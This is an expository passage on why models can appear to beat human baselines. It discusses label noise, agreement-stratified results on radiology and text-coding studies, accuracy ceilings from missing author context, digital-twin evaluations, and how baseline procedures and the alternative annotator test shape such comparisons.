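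The confidence for SST-2 is low mainly because its test set has only 1,821 sentences, against 10,000 for SNLI. All these figures also depend on the assumptions, which the team could not check on either benchmark. The assumption about shared errors is easier to accept for SNLI, where anyone can work out the answer from the two sentences, than for the film reviews in SST-2. A reviewer knows whether a lukewarm phrase was meant as praise, but a panel and a model may both misread it. Xu and colleagues advise users of the method to check the assumptions where they can and to collect a small set of true labels, which for reviews would mean asking the reviewers.

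### Agreed cases and disputed ones

An average over all items can hide where a model's apparent successes come from. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use coin tosses to explain why in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. They assume that if a share p of experts gives the majority label for an item, another expert will match that label with probability p. That expert's expected accuracy on N such items is then p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N).

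On 100 items that each split the experts 60–40, another expert will score about 60 and has roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. Someone who labels at random will score about 50. On 100 items where nine experts in ten agree, the expert will score about 90 and the random labeller will still score about 50. The expert's lead over the random labeller is therefore only about 10 points on the disputed items, compared with about 40 on the others.

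Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled each image, and their majority vote was the target. Three other radiologists provided the human baseline, and the team tested four general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI. One task was to decide whether the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. Results for the three radiologists and two of the models were as follows.

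| Panel's vote | X-rays | Radiologists: F1 | Gemini 3: F1 | GPT-5.1: F1 | Radiologists: accuracy | Gemini 3: accuracy | GPT-5.1: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

The radiologists' F1 falls from 0.98 on the X-rays the panel agreed on to 0.72 on the most disputed ones, while the models' F1 stays near 0.76. On the agreed images, the models miss devices that every radiologist on the panel could see and report devices that they could all tell were absent. Someone who looked only at the disputed images would miss these errors and could conclude that the models had overtaken radiologists.

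Even the models' small F1 lead on the disputed images is doubtful. The panel's majority saw a device in 58% of them, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.73, which is also higher than the radiologists' score. The radiologists are still more accurate than the models. With 50 images, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 7 points.

For support devices, the pooled score shows that the models did worse than the radiologists (0.78 for both models against 0.93). It is more misleading for an enlarged heart, where the radiologists' F1 was 0.68 and Gemini 3's was 0.66, but the figures were 0.70 and 0.35 on the X-rays where the panel was unanimous. Only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

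Elangovan and colleagues also use the coin-toss model to answer Richie and colleagues, arguing that any classifier's expected accuracy on 60–40 items is 60% and that chance can explain a model scoring somewhat above people. But chance cannot explain the model's lead in the simulations, which was an average over 100 runs. The two papers describe different kinds of noise. If every judge has an 80% chance of finding the shared answer on each item, a panel of five will split 3–2 by chance on about a quarter of the items. On those items, another judge would match the majority 68% of the time, and a model that always finds the shared answer would match it 80% of the time.

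Most of the disagreement among radiologists was on a small group of hard X-rays. If slips were spread evenly across the images, a new radiologist would match a unanimous panel only about 80% of the time, but the actual figure for support devices was 98%. On the hard images, a model has little chance of genuinely agreeing with radiologists more than they agree with each other.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement and giving the most weight to items on which experts agree. This is good advice for X-rays but less useful for finding out what an author meant, because five strangers can all misread a joke in the same way.

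### Fourteen text-coding studies

Nakamura and colleagues looked for the same pattern in political science. They took one yes-or-no category (such as whether a campaign message is negative) and 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. The three team members and 13 language models each coded every text. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

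Agreement between the three people ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to slightly below zero for emotional rhetoric. In the seven studies where it was higher, it averaged 0.61, and the models' agreement with people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28, and the models' agreement with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Both model ranges exclude Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model. So every recent model exceeded human–human agreement on the tasks where people agreed less, but most did not on the tasks where people agreed more. An apparent advantage caused by noise in the human labels would show this pattern.

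The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. The team set aside each coder in turn. In the more reliable studies, the models matched that coder on 89% of texts when the other two agreed and on 66% when they did not. Subject specialists did no better on contested texts. Five of them coded small sets of texts from two of the studies, and they agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed and 60% of the time on texts where the models were most divided. A study of chatbot conversations, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), likewise found that a model judge matched the most common human label more often when more of the five labellers agreed.

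Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as coders, meaning that their labels alone give little reason to prefer one to the other. The human coders had no training or practice round, and the team acknowledges that trained coders would probably agree more. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, helped draft the coding instructions, which might have favoured the models. But the team got similar results with three sets of original instructions written by experts, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation.

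The largest improvement came from better instructions. For a study of how advisers discuss an adversary's domestic politics, the team wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and the people and models coded the texts again. Agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. It probably helped the three coders that they had written the new rules and seen the texts before, but most of the recent models also improved without these advantages. Much of the apparent noise therefore came from missing information about what the researchers wanted to count, which written instructions could supply to both people and models.

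### Estimating what a group thinks

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for models by choosing a target that suits them. The target is the share of a group, such as women in the United States, that would call a comment toxic. No single person can observe this share, so a member of the group has to estimate it, just as a model does.

If k people or model runs each give an estimate and a researcher averages them, the expected squared error is

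error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the bias, how far the estimates are off on average. V is the variance, how much single estimates scatter around their average, and γ is the correlation between their errors. Adding more estimates shrinks only the last term. It doesn't reduce the bias or γV, the part of the scatter that the estimators share. A model's estimates barely scatter, so it can beat a small group of people if its bias is modest.

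The main test used 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women and 54 men gave their own ratings of each comment. Other people and a range of language models then estimated the share of each group who found the comment toxic, without seeing the ratings. For both groups, a single estimate from each of three GPT models had a smaller error than a single person's estimate. People tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic. They were less accurate when estimating the other gender's reactions, especially when women estimated men's.

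For women's reactions, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct labels, which are women's yes-or-no answers about their own reactions. An estimate with that accuracy can still be far off. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. One randomly chosen woman's answer is either 0 or 1, and its expected squared error as an estimate of 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging four women's answers reduces this to 0.06. A model that estimated the share at 35%, which is 25 points too low, would have a squared error of 0.0625, so it would be almost as accurate as the four-answer average. Such estimates are still useful to someone who can afford only a few labels per comment.

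Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't help much either, since its answers hardly vary and the bias stays. Combining models from different developers reduced the error modestly. Asking models to reason before answering often made their estimates worse. In their reasoning traces, the models seem to drift away from estimating how many people would object and instead decide whether the comment meets the definition of toxicity.

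Amin and colleagues expect people to keep an advantage when a group is small, specific and close-knit, so that its members know each other's views well and a model has little to go on. Part of the evidence comes from a second dataset, with over 100 safety ratings for each of 350 chatbot conversations. One model's error grew as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women of particular ethnic groups, and it was generally larger for less common racial groups. But the dataset has no human estimates, so it shows only that the model got worse. Also, for many models, narrowing the target from young people to young men with little education did not make prediction harder.

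The direct evidence for a human advantage comes from a comparison of men with non-binary people. The models' estimates for non-binary people were still closer overall than those of individual human estimators. But people were significantly better than most models at telling which comments the two groups would rate differently. The models had apparently learned how toxic a comment would seem to people in general better than they had learned what set this group apart. (Only about 15 non-binary people rated each comment, so the target is also less certain than for men or women.)

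All of these results concern a group average. The formula treats a woman's answer about her own reaction as a noisy estimate of what women think, and the differences between women as variance to average away. That is sensible for a platform that wants to know how its users will react to a comment, but wrong if the question is how one particular woman reacted. If a model correctly estimates that 60% of women find a comment toxic, its best guess for each woman is "toxic", which is wrong for 40% of them. Each of those women could have given the right answer herself, although the formula would have scored her answer as further from the target than the model's.

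## How missing context limits every outside judge

A judge who has to guess one author's label faces the same problem as a model that knows only a group's average reaction. The accuracy lost to missing context is the difference between the highest possible accuracy for judges who see only the item and that for judges who also know what the author knew.

### Two ceilings

Let Y be the author's label, X the material a judge can see (such as a prompt and two pictures) and C the author's private context. For a judge who sees only X, the ceiling is the one from the teddy bear example, which is the probability of the likeliest label, averaged over all items (written E):

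A<sub>X</sub> = E[max P(y | X)]

A judge who also knows the context has the ceiling

A<sub>XC</sub> = E[max P(y | X, C)]

The second ceiling is never lower than the first, because a judge who knows the context can always ignore it. A label's probability given X alone is an average of its probabilities across the possible contexts. A judge without the context has to choose one label for all of them, and the chance of being right is that label's average. A judge with the context can choose the most likely label in each, which is at least as good. The two ceilings are equal if the same label is the best guess in every context.

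A person or model judging from X alone cannot expect to score above A<sub>X</sub>. When a model beats outsiders who had the same information, it has come closer to A<sub>X</sub> than they did, but this doesn't show how far A<sub>X</sub> is below A<sub>XC</sub>. If a model did score above A<sub>X</sub> on a large test, some of the context must have leaked into its input.

Suppose that, for a given prompt, 70% of authors want a polished image and 30% want a literal one that follows the prompt to the letter. Everyone sees one image of each kind, and authors pick the kind they want 95% of the time. The share who pick the polished image is

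0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

A model that always answers "polished" therefore scores 68%, which is A<sub>X</sub>. A judge who knows what each author wanted scores 95%, which is A<sub>XC</sub>. Now take an outsider who has a good sense of what authors like and guesses "polished" 68% of the time, but can't tell which authors are which. The outsider's expected score is

0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.565

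The model scores about 12 points higher than the outsider without any information about individual authors. It misjudges 95% of the authors who wanted a literal image. The outsider had the same knowledge of authors in general and would have tied with the model by following its policy, but lost by spreading guesses across the answers instead of always choosing the more likely one.

People do guess this way. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 2,058 Americans a long series of surveys that included a test of this habit. Participants chose the best strategy, always backing the likelier outcome, in only about 30% of cases. Language models simulating them chose it every time.

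| Who predicts the author's pick | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outsider who guesses "polished" 68% of the time | 56.5% |
| Model that always answers "polished" | 68% |
| The author's own earlier pick | 90.5% |
| Judge who knows what the author wanted | 95% |

The model is wrong 32% of the time. Knowing what the author wanted would remove 27 of those 32 percentage points, and the other 5 come from label noise.

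Missing context would not lower the judge's ceiling if authors who wanted a literal image still picked the polished one 60% of the time, perhaps because the literal image was badly drawn. "Polished" would then be the best guess for every author, and the ceiling would be 84.5% with or without the context.

### Disagreement with others and with oneself

When one of these authors sees the same pair of images again, they repeat their earlier pick 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), and the 9.5% of cases where they switch are closer to noise. Two authors drawn at random pick the same image only 56.5% of the time, and most of their disagreement comes from wanting different things, which is context. A researcher who had only the 56.5% figure might conclude that authors' preferences are almost random.

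Chew and colleagues make a similar distinction when they split the error in a label into three parts:

ε<sub>ijt</sub> = β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>

Here β<sub>j</sub> is the difficulty of item j, ρ<sub>i</sub> is a stable tendency of person i, and σ<sub>ijt</sub> is whatever affected that person on occasion t, such as tiredness, hunger or a noisy room. Only σ<sub>ijt</sub> changes when the same person labels the same item again.

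Although retest agreement is not itself the ceiling, it does set limits on where the ceiling can be. If a person's two answers are independent draws from the same probabilities, the chance that they match is the sum of the squared probabilities. That sum is never more than the largest probability and never less than its square. Averaged over items, this gives

retest agreement ≤ ceiling ≤ √(retest agreement)

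For the authors in the example, the ceiling must be between 90.5% and 95.1%. It is near the top of that range because the slips are spread evenly, as in the first example with the moderators.

Real retests can break the assumption of independence. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look steadier than they are. They look less steady than they are when the context changes between the two sessions. An author who wanted a birthday card in March and a game villain in April will pick differently for a good reason, but the change will look like noise in the retest. A longer gap between sessions reduces the effect of memory but gives purposes more time to change.

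### Films rated more than once

Researchers who build recommender systems, which predict how a user will rate a film or a product, have thought about this limit for longer than most. They call it the "magic barrier". They usually measure a system's error by the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. If a user's rating of a film is a stable opinion plus noise, the best possible system predicts the stable opinion every time, and the only error left is the noise:

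barrier = √(average of σ²<sub>ui</sub>)

where σ²<sub>ui</sub> is the variance in user u's ratings of item i when the user rates it repeatedly. An estimate of the barrier therefore requires people to rate the same thing more than once.

In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had 67 people watch ten film and television trailers and rate them on a five-star scale five times. The researchers analysed only five of the trailers and used the others to make it harder for participants to remember their earlier ratings. Participants gave a trailer the same rating all five times in only about 35% of cases.

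Jasberg and Sizov put the barrier in this experiment at about 0.73 stars, but they seem to have calculated it from only the 213 of the 335 combinations of person and trailer in which the rating varied. If the other 122 are included with zero variance, the barrier falls to about 0.58 stars.

They then applied the noise from their experiment to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict viewers' film ratings. This gave a barrier of 0.669, compared with the winning system's error of 0.857, so they concluded that the winner could have improved by about 20%. The estimate assumes that Netflix viewers waver about films as much as 67 online workers wavered about trailers, which nobody had measured.

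Predicting a viewer's rating from their own earlier rating gives an error of √2 times the barrier, because both ratings contain noise. If the barrier is 0.669, that error is about 0.95, so the winning system predicted viewers' ratings better than their own earlier ratings would have, though it still fell well short of the best possible score. But if the barrier were 0.58, the error would be about 0.83, and the earlier ratings would beat the system. The comparison therefore depends on a noise estimate that can shift with a small change in method.

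Noise also makes it hard to rank good systems. Jasberg and Sizov scored three artificial recommenders on each round of ratings. One was the theoretical optimum, which predicts each person's average rating exactly, yet it did not come first in every round. In their simulations, ranking two systems carried a considerable risk of error when the noise added to their predictions differed by less than 15%.

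In the definition of the magic barrier, a person's stable taste is something a system could in principle learn, and only context that changes from one rating to the next, such as a viewer's mood, counts as noise. A recommender that lacks facts about a person's stable taste will therefore fall short of the barrier.

### Digital twins and the people they imitate

Retest agreement has become the usual measure for "digital twins", which are language models that use information about a person to answer questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked with an AI interviewer for two hours and completed surveys and behavioural experiments. The twins predicted the participants' answers to held-out questions from the General Social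 Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

According to the November 2026 revision of the paper, twins with only demographic facts, such as age and sex, were right 60.4% of the time. Twins with the interview scored 69.4%, and twins with the interview and survey answers scored 72.8%. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers. The twins with the most information therefore reached 92% of the participants' consistency, and the twins with only demographic facts reached 76%.

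This is good evidence that context about a person can help a model predict that person's answers. But scoring 92% of retest agreement doesn't mean predicting 92% of what was predictable. If the scores count exact matches and each participant's two answers were independent draws, the best possible score is between 79.5% and 89% (√0.795). A twin that matched participants' answers as often as they matched their own could therefore still be almost ten points below the best possible score.

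*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller benefit from context. The digital twins of the *Twin-2K-500* participants had each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The team invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article, and asked the twins the same questions.

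| Information about the person | Park and colleagues: General Social Survey | Peng and colleagues: 19 new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Not given | 62.9% |
| None | Not given | 73.4% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 74.6% |
| Extensive self-reports | 72.8% | 74.8% |

Only figures in the same column are comparable, because the questions differ between the studies and Peng and colleagues give partial credit for near misses. Extensive self-reports added 12 points over demographic facts in one study but only 0.2 points in the other, a gain that could be due to chance.

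The accuracy measure understates how much the full record helped the twins. Peng and colleagues also calculated, for each question, how well the twins' answers tracked differences between people. The average correlation was 0.20 with the full record, 0.15 with demographic facts and 0.08 with no information, though even 0.20 is low. The subject matter probably explains much of the remaining contrast, since a two-hour conversation about someone's life is likely to touch on the attitudes that the General Social Survey covers. Peng and colleagues raise a similar concern, noting that readers can't judge how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions because the data are not public.

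### A guess that ignores the person

In the original test of *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia and colleagues repeated 88 questions in the survey's final wave. Participants matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, and the twins scored 71.7%, about 88% of that. Random guessing scored 59.2%, so the twins closed only 56% of the gap between guessing and the participants' accuracy.

Random guessing is also too easy a comparison. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, rebuilt the test and added a baseline that uses no information about the person. For each question, it predicts the average of the other participants' answers. This baseline reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, and the twins reached 89.0%. It also beat the language models in all three other datasets in the paper.

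The average answer to a question is a guess from X alone, like "polished" in the image example. (The median would be slightly better. Jasberg and Sizov point out that it is the best single prediction when a score depends on the absolute distance from the true answer.) The comparison isn't entirely fair to the twins, since the baseline had other people's answers to the same question and the twins did not. But it shows that a predictor can score close to retest accuracy without using any information about the individual.

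To measure that knowledge, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, which left how far that person differed from the average. Participants had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the team could separate the lasting part of these differences from the temporary part.

| Part of people's departures from the average | Share of variance |
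|---|---|
| Stable tendency to answer high or low in general | 6.4% |
| Stable response to the particular question | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The two stable parts add up to 61.2%, the most any predictor could explain if the noise is unpredictable. The twins explained 5.3%. A person's own earlier answer, which is noisy too, would explain about 37% (0.612 squared). Most of what the twins missed was therefore stable information about the person that they did not have or did not use.

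Most of this information concerned particular questions. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. A general description of the person would not reveal either fact. Similarly, a long file on an author may not mention their purpose for one picture. The twins did much better when their records were relevant to the question. On ten questions about support for government policies, they recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance from people's responses to particular questions, compared with 0.4 points on the 29 questions outside that task.

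Missing context is not the whole explanation. Ahn and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on the same records, together with other participants' answers to each question, and it explained 15.4% of the variance in people's departures from the average. The records therefore contained useful information that the language model did not extract, although the statistical model had the advantage of learning from how other people's records related to their answers. The study can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from absent facts and how much from poor use of the available ones.

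Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) did not solve the problem. In the two datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model recovered less of people's responses to particular questions. In Peng and colleagues' studies, fine-tuning made the twins' answers vary almost as much as people's do, but the differences between twins mostly didn't match the differences between the people they represented.

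Park and colleagues report a better result from fine-tuning, which raised accuracy on the General Social Survey to 75.2%. However, their model had trained on other participants' answers to the target questions, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what people usually answer. A baseline like Ahn and colleagues' would help show whether it did.

Other work supports the need for such a baseline. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce individuals' answers to personality questionnaires and finds that many models achieve low average error by staying close to the population's typical answers. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that a twin's accuracy on held-out questions does not establish how many human answers a researcher could do without.

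A single retest figure can also hide large differences between questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compares 68 questions from *Twin-2K-500* and finds that a language model did worse on questions that people answered less consistently (a rank correlation of 0.64). The paper suggests that ambiguous wording may cause trouble for both people and the model. But some of this correlation is unavoidable, because no model can predict random changes of mind. A low score means the model is missing something about people if they answer the question consistently, but the same score may be close to the best possible if they don't.

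### Ceilings from disagreement between annotators

Retests are expensive and most datasets don't include them. Many datasets do have labels from several annotators for each item, and researchers can use the spread of those labels to estimate a ceiling. If the probability that a random annotator gives label y to item i is p<sub>i</sub>(y), no predictor can have an error rate on that item below

e<sub>i</sub> = 1 − max p<sub>i</sub>(y)

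This is another form of the first ceiling, with a random annotator's label as the target. Inoshita (2026) uses it in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* to assess how close emotion classifiers are to the best possible score.

The paper also uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that sets a minimum error rate based on how spread out the labels are:

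H ≤ h(e) + e log<sub>2</sub>(K − 1)

H is the entropy of the labels (zero when everyone agrees and higher when the labels are more spread out), K is the number of possible labels, e is the error rate, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. Fano's limit can be loose. If annotators split 60–40 between two labels and never use a third, the inequality gives a minimum error rate of 22%, while the true minimum is 40%. The direct formula is therefore better when the probabilities are known.

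In practice, researchers don't know how annotators in general would split on an item, and a few annotators per item can give a very misleading estimate. Suppose annotators in general split 60–40 on a comment, so that the ceiling on agreement is 60%. If three of them label it, they will all agree 28% of the time and split two to one otherwise. A researcher who treated the split among those three as the true split would estimate an average ceiling of 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × ⅔, or 76%.

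Inoshita's main dataset, GoEmotions, contains online comments, each labeled by an average of 3.4 annotators. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the observed shares imply an accuracy ceiling of about 74%. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to 61%. Assuming instead that some labels were careless slips, and removing their estimated effect, raises the ceiling to 80%. The classifier Inoshita tested was 61% accurate, which is at the ceiling or up to 19 points below it, depending on the method.

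Inoshita expresses the same uncertainty as the share of the classifier's errors that no model could avoid, with estimates from 38% to 103%. A figure above 100% means the classifier scored higher than its supposed ceiling. Inoshita sensibly treats this as a warning that the estimate is wrong or that test labels have leaked into training, rather than as superhuman performance. The paper also uses separate groups of annotators to estimate the ceiling and to score the classifier, because otherwise chance agreement in one small group would affect both. After further checks, Inoshita claims only that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

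"Unavoidable" here applies only to a model that sees just the text and has to predict the label chosen by a random member of this group of annotators, who worked under particular instructions with a particular list of emotions. Inoshita states that a model with information from outside the text could exceed the limit without contradicting the mathematics.

Unlike the magic barrier and the twins' retest yardstick, this kind of ceiling counts all missing context as noise, including facts that never change. Applying the formula to many authors' picks in the image example would give a ceiling of 68% and count the other 32 percentage points as unavoidable error, but asking the authors what they wanted would remove 27 of those points.

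## How the choice of human baseline changes the result

The same model can beat people or lose to them depending on how researchers test the people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on questions about pictures. The researchers took 960 questions from ten published tests and reduced each to two possible answers. Participants saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing the picture.

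| Time with the picture | Question only after the picture | Question before the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of the twenty models that answered the same questions, thirteen beat the people who glimpsed the picture and then read the question, but only six beat the people who read the question first and had unlimited time. A glimpse is an unusually harsh baseline, so the full 14-point range overstates the effect of an ordinary difference in procedure. But even among people with unlimited time, changing only the order of question and picture changed scores by five points, twice PickScore's lead over the annotators in the image contest.

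Even in the most generous condition, people were held back because they could not zoom in. They scored 60.6% on V\*, which tests fine detail in large images, although the published human score for the full test is about 99%. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen. Three detail-heavy tests made up 30% of the questions but 76% of those that the stronger models got right and most people got wrong. A baseline without zoom therefore favours the model. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5% overall, but it is unclear how much of its 12.5-point lead would remain if people could enlarge the pictures.

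The number of answer options also affects the result. Restoring the original two to five options for some questions lowered people's accuracy by 16 to 21 points and models' accuracy by 18 to 26. If one side chooses from fewer options, it gains an advantage larger than most reported leads.

### Pay, training, instructions and pooling

Earlier claims that models outperform people on language tests had similar problems. SuperGLUE is a set of ten language tests, and by 2023 the best systems outscored people on six of them. Declerck and colleagues examined how the human scores were obtained. On a reading test whose workers earned $3.60 an hour, the best system led by 4.7 points. On another, whose makers did not report any pay, it led by 7.8. On six of the tests, workers earned $23.75 an hour, practised on 30 examples, and had to do at least as well as the median worker to continue. On those six,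 the best systems led by at most 3.4 points, and people led on three. This pattern fits the expectation that low pay and little practice favour the model, but it is only suggestive because the tests also differ in difficulty.

Screening workers also raises the human baseline, but it changes the claim, because a model that loses to selected workers might still beat people in general. Comparing the model with the best person available would be stricter. Declerck and colleagues point out that chess and quiz-show programs played against champions, while language systems are usually compared with an average worker.

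The number of people and items mainly affects how precise the human score is. For one SuperGLUE test, the human score came from 100 questions, while the systems answered all 3,245. A human score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, nearly as large as the best system's lead of 3.4.

When instructions are vague, a model trained on labelled examples has an advantage over human annotators. In one test, people decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The official labels follow the divisions between meanings in dictionaries and similar resources, which the annotators never saw. Declerck and colleagues gave six of these pairs to 25 people at a conference, and the majority contradicted the official label on three. Most thought that "fall" meant different things in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", but the official label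 is "same". The six pairs may be harder than most, so the result can't be taken as an error rate for the whole test. Still, a trained system can learn from the labels how dictionaries divide meanings, which annotators without the definitions have to guess.

The annotators in *Judge's Verdict* had much better preparation. They studied worked examples, did a pilot of 350 tasks and had to reach 80% accuracy before starting. Like the models, they compared each answer with a reference answer. Only 4 of the 54 models agreed with the annotators noticeably more than the annotators agreed with each other, and even those leads were tiny. The reference answers probably helped as much as the training, because they left less room for interpretation.

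Pooling several people's answers by vote, instead of using one person's, usually raises the human score because it removes individual mistakes. On SQuAD1.1, where one worker's answer served as the human prediction, the best systems led humans by 8.3 points. On SQuAD2.0, where the human prediction was the majority vote of nearly five workers on average, the lead was 4.1 points. The guidelines for the second test also allowed a minute per question instead of 24 seconds, so pooling was not the only change.

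### What researchers report

Readers often cannot check any of these choices. Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. One paper mentioned a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the studies may still have been careful, but nobody can reproduce them from the papers.

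Several groups have proposed standards for human baselines. Declerck and colleagues want researchers to train and pay participants properly, describe who they were and how they worked, and publish each person's answers so that others can recompute the human score as an average, a vote or the best individual's result. Wei and colleagues argue that human baselines should be run more rigorously and described more fully, and they provide a reporting checklist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers must also disclose any differences between the human test and the AI test, or explain why they have no human baseline.

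*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three developers included some of the recommended details about their tests, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

Kang and colleagues add that people and models should get the same items, answer options and scoring. They recommend showing people the question first, letting them look for as long as they like, and letting them zoom in when a test depends on detail. These standards make it easier to tell whether a comparison was fair, but a fair comparison can still test for the wrong thing.

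### One model and two panels

SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of news articles, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had a language model rate the same summaries and correlated its scores with the experts' average ratings and, separately, with the crowdworkers'.

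| Quality | Model and experts | Model and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The model's correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. A developer would call the model a good judge after comparing it only with the experts, but useless after comparing it only with the crowdworkers.

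The model agreed more with the experts than with the crowdworkers, and its weakness does not explain the gap. Narayanan tested six versions, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. From smallest to largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's ratings did.

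Each crowdworker's ratings correlated closely with those of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Their ratings depended partly on which article was being summarized, but hardly at all on which system wrote the summary. The ratings were therefore of little use for comparing systems, which is the purpose of the collection.

Researchers who worry about noisy labels often correct for them. They estimate a panel's reliability R, which is roughly the correlation they would expect between its average ratings and those of a second panel of the same kind and size. They then divide the observed correlation by √R. For coherence, R is 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so both panels look sound. The correction raises the model's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64:

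0.568 / √0.79 = 0.64

and its correlation with the crowdworkers from 0.030 to 0.033:

0.030 / √0.83 = 0.033

Correcting for noise shows what the correlation would be if the same panel had no random variation, but it cannot detect that the panel was measuring the wrong thing. If a clerical error had attached the crowdworkers' ratings to the wrong summaries, the five workers would still agree with each other, so the correction would not reveal the mistake. Similarly, a panel of strangers can rate how a post reads very reliably without measuring what its author meant.

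The two panels got the same instructions but followed different procedures. The experts rated the summaries twice, and the second time they could see each other's first ratings. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds, so some of that agreement may come from seeing each other's ratings. The crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. Narayanan does not identify why the panels diverged or claim that the experts were right. The comparison also rests on one dataset, SummEval, which is the only one of the 13 resources Narayanan examined that supports it at the level of individual items. Two datasets of chatbot conversations also have separate groups rating every item, but all the responses in them come from a single model, so there are no systems to compare.

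### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a model is good enough to take over labelling from people. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For categorical labels, it works as follows.

1. Leave one person out. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out.
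2. Let ρ<sub>f</sub> be the proportion of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and ρ<sub>h</sub> the proportion on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Check whether ρ<sub>f</sub> is significantly greater than ρ<sub>h</sub> − ε, where ε is an allowance for the cost of human labels. If so, the model wins against this person.
4. Repeat the comparison for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

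Calderon and colleagues recommend a larger ε for people who cost more to hire: 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose a moderator called Ana and a model each label 100 posts. The model is closer to the other moderators on 10 posts, Ana is closer on 14, and they tie on 76, so ρ<sub>f</sub> is 0.86 and ρ<sub>h</sub> is 0.90. With an ε of 0.2, the model wins. With an ε of 0.1, its shortfall of 0.04 is still within the allowance, but 100 posts are too few to rule out chance, so it doesn't win. The same labels therefore count as a win for the model if Ana is an expert but not if she is a crowdworker.

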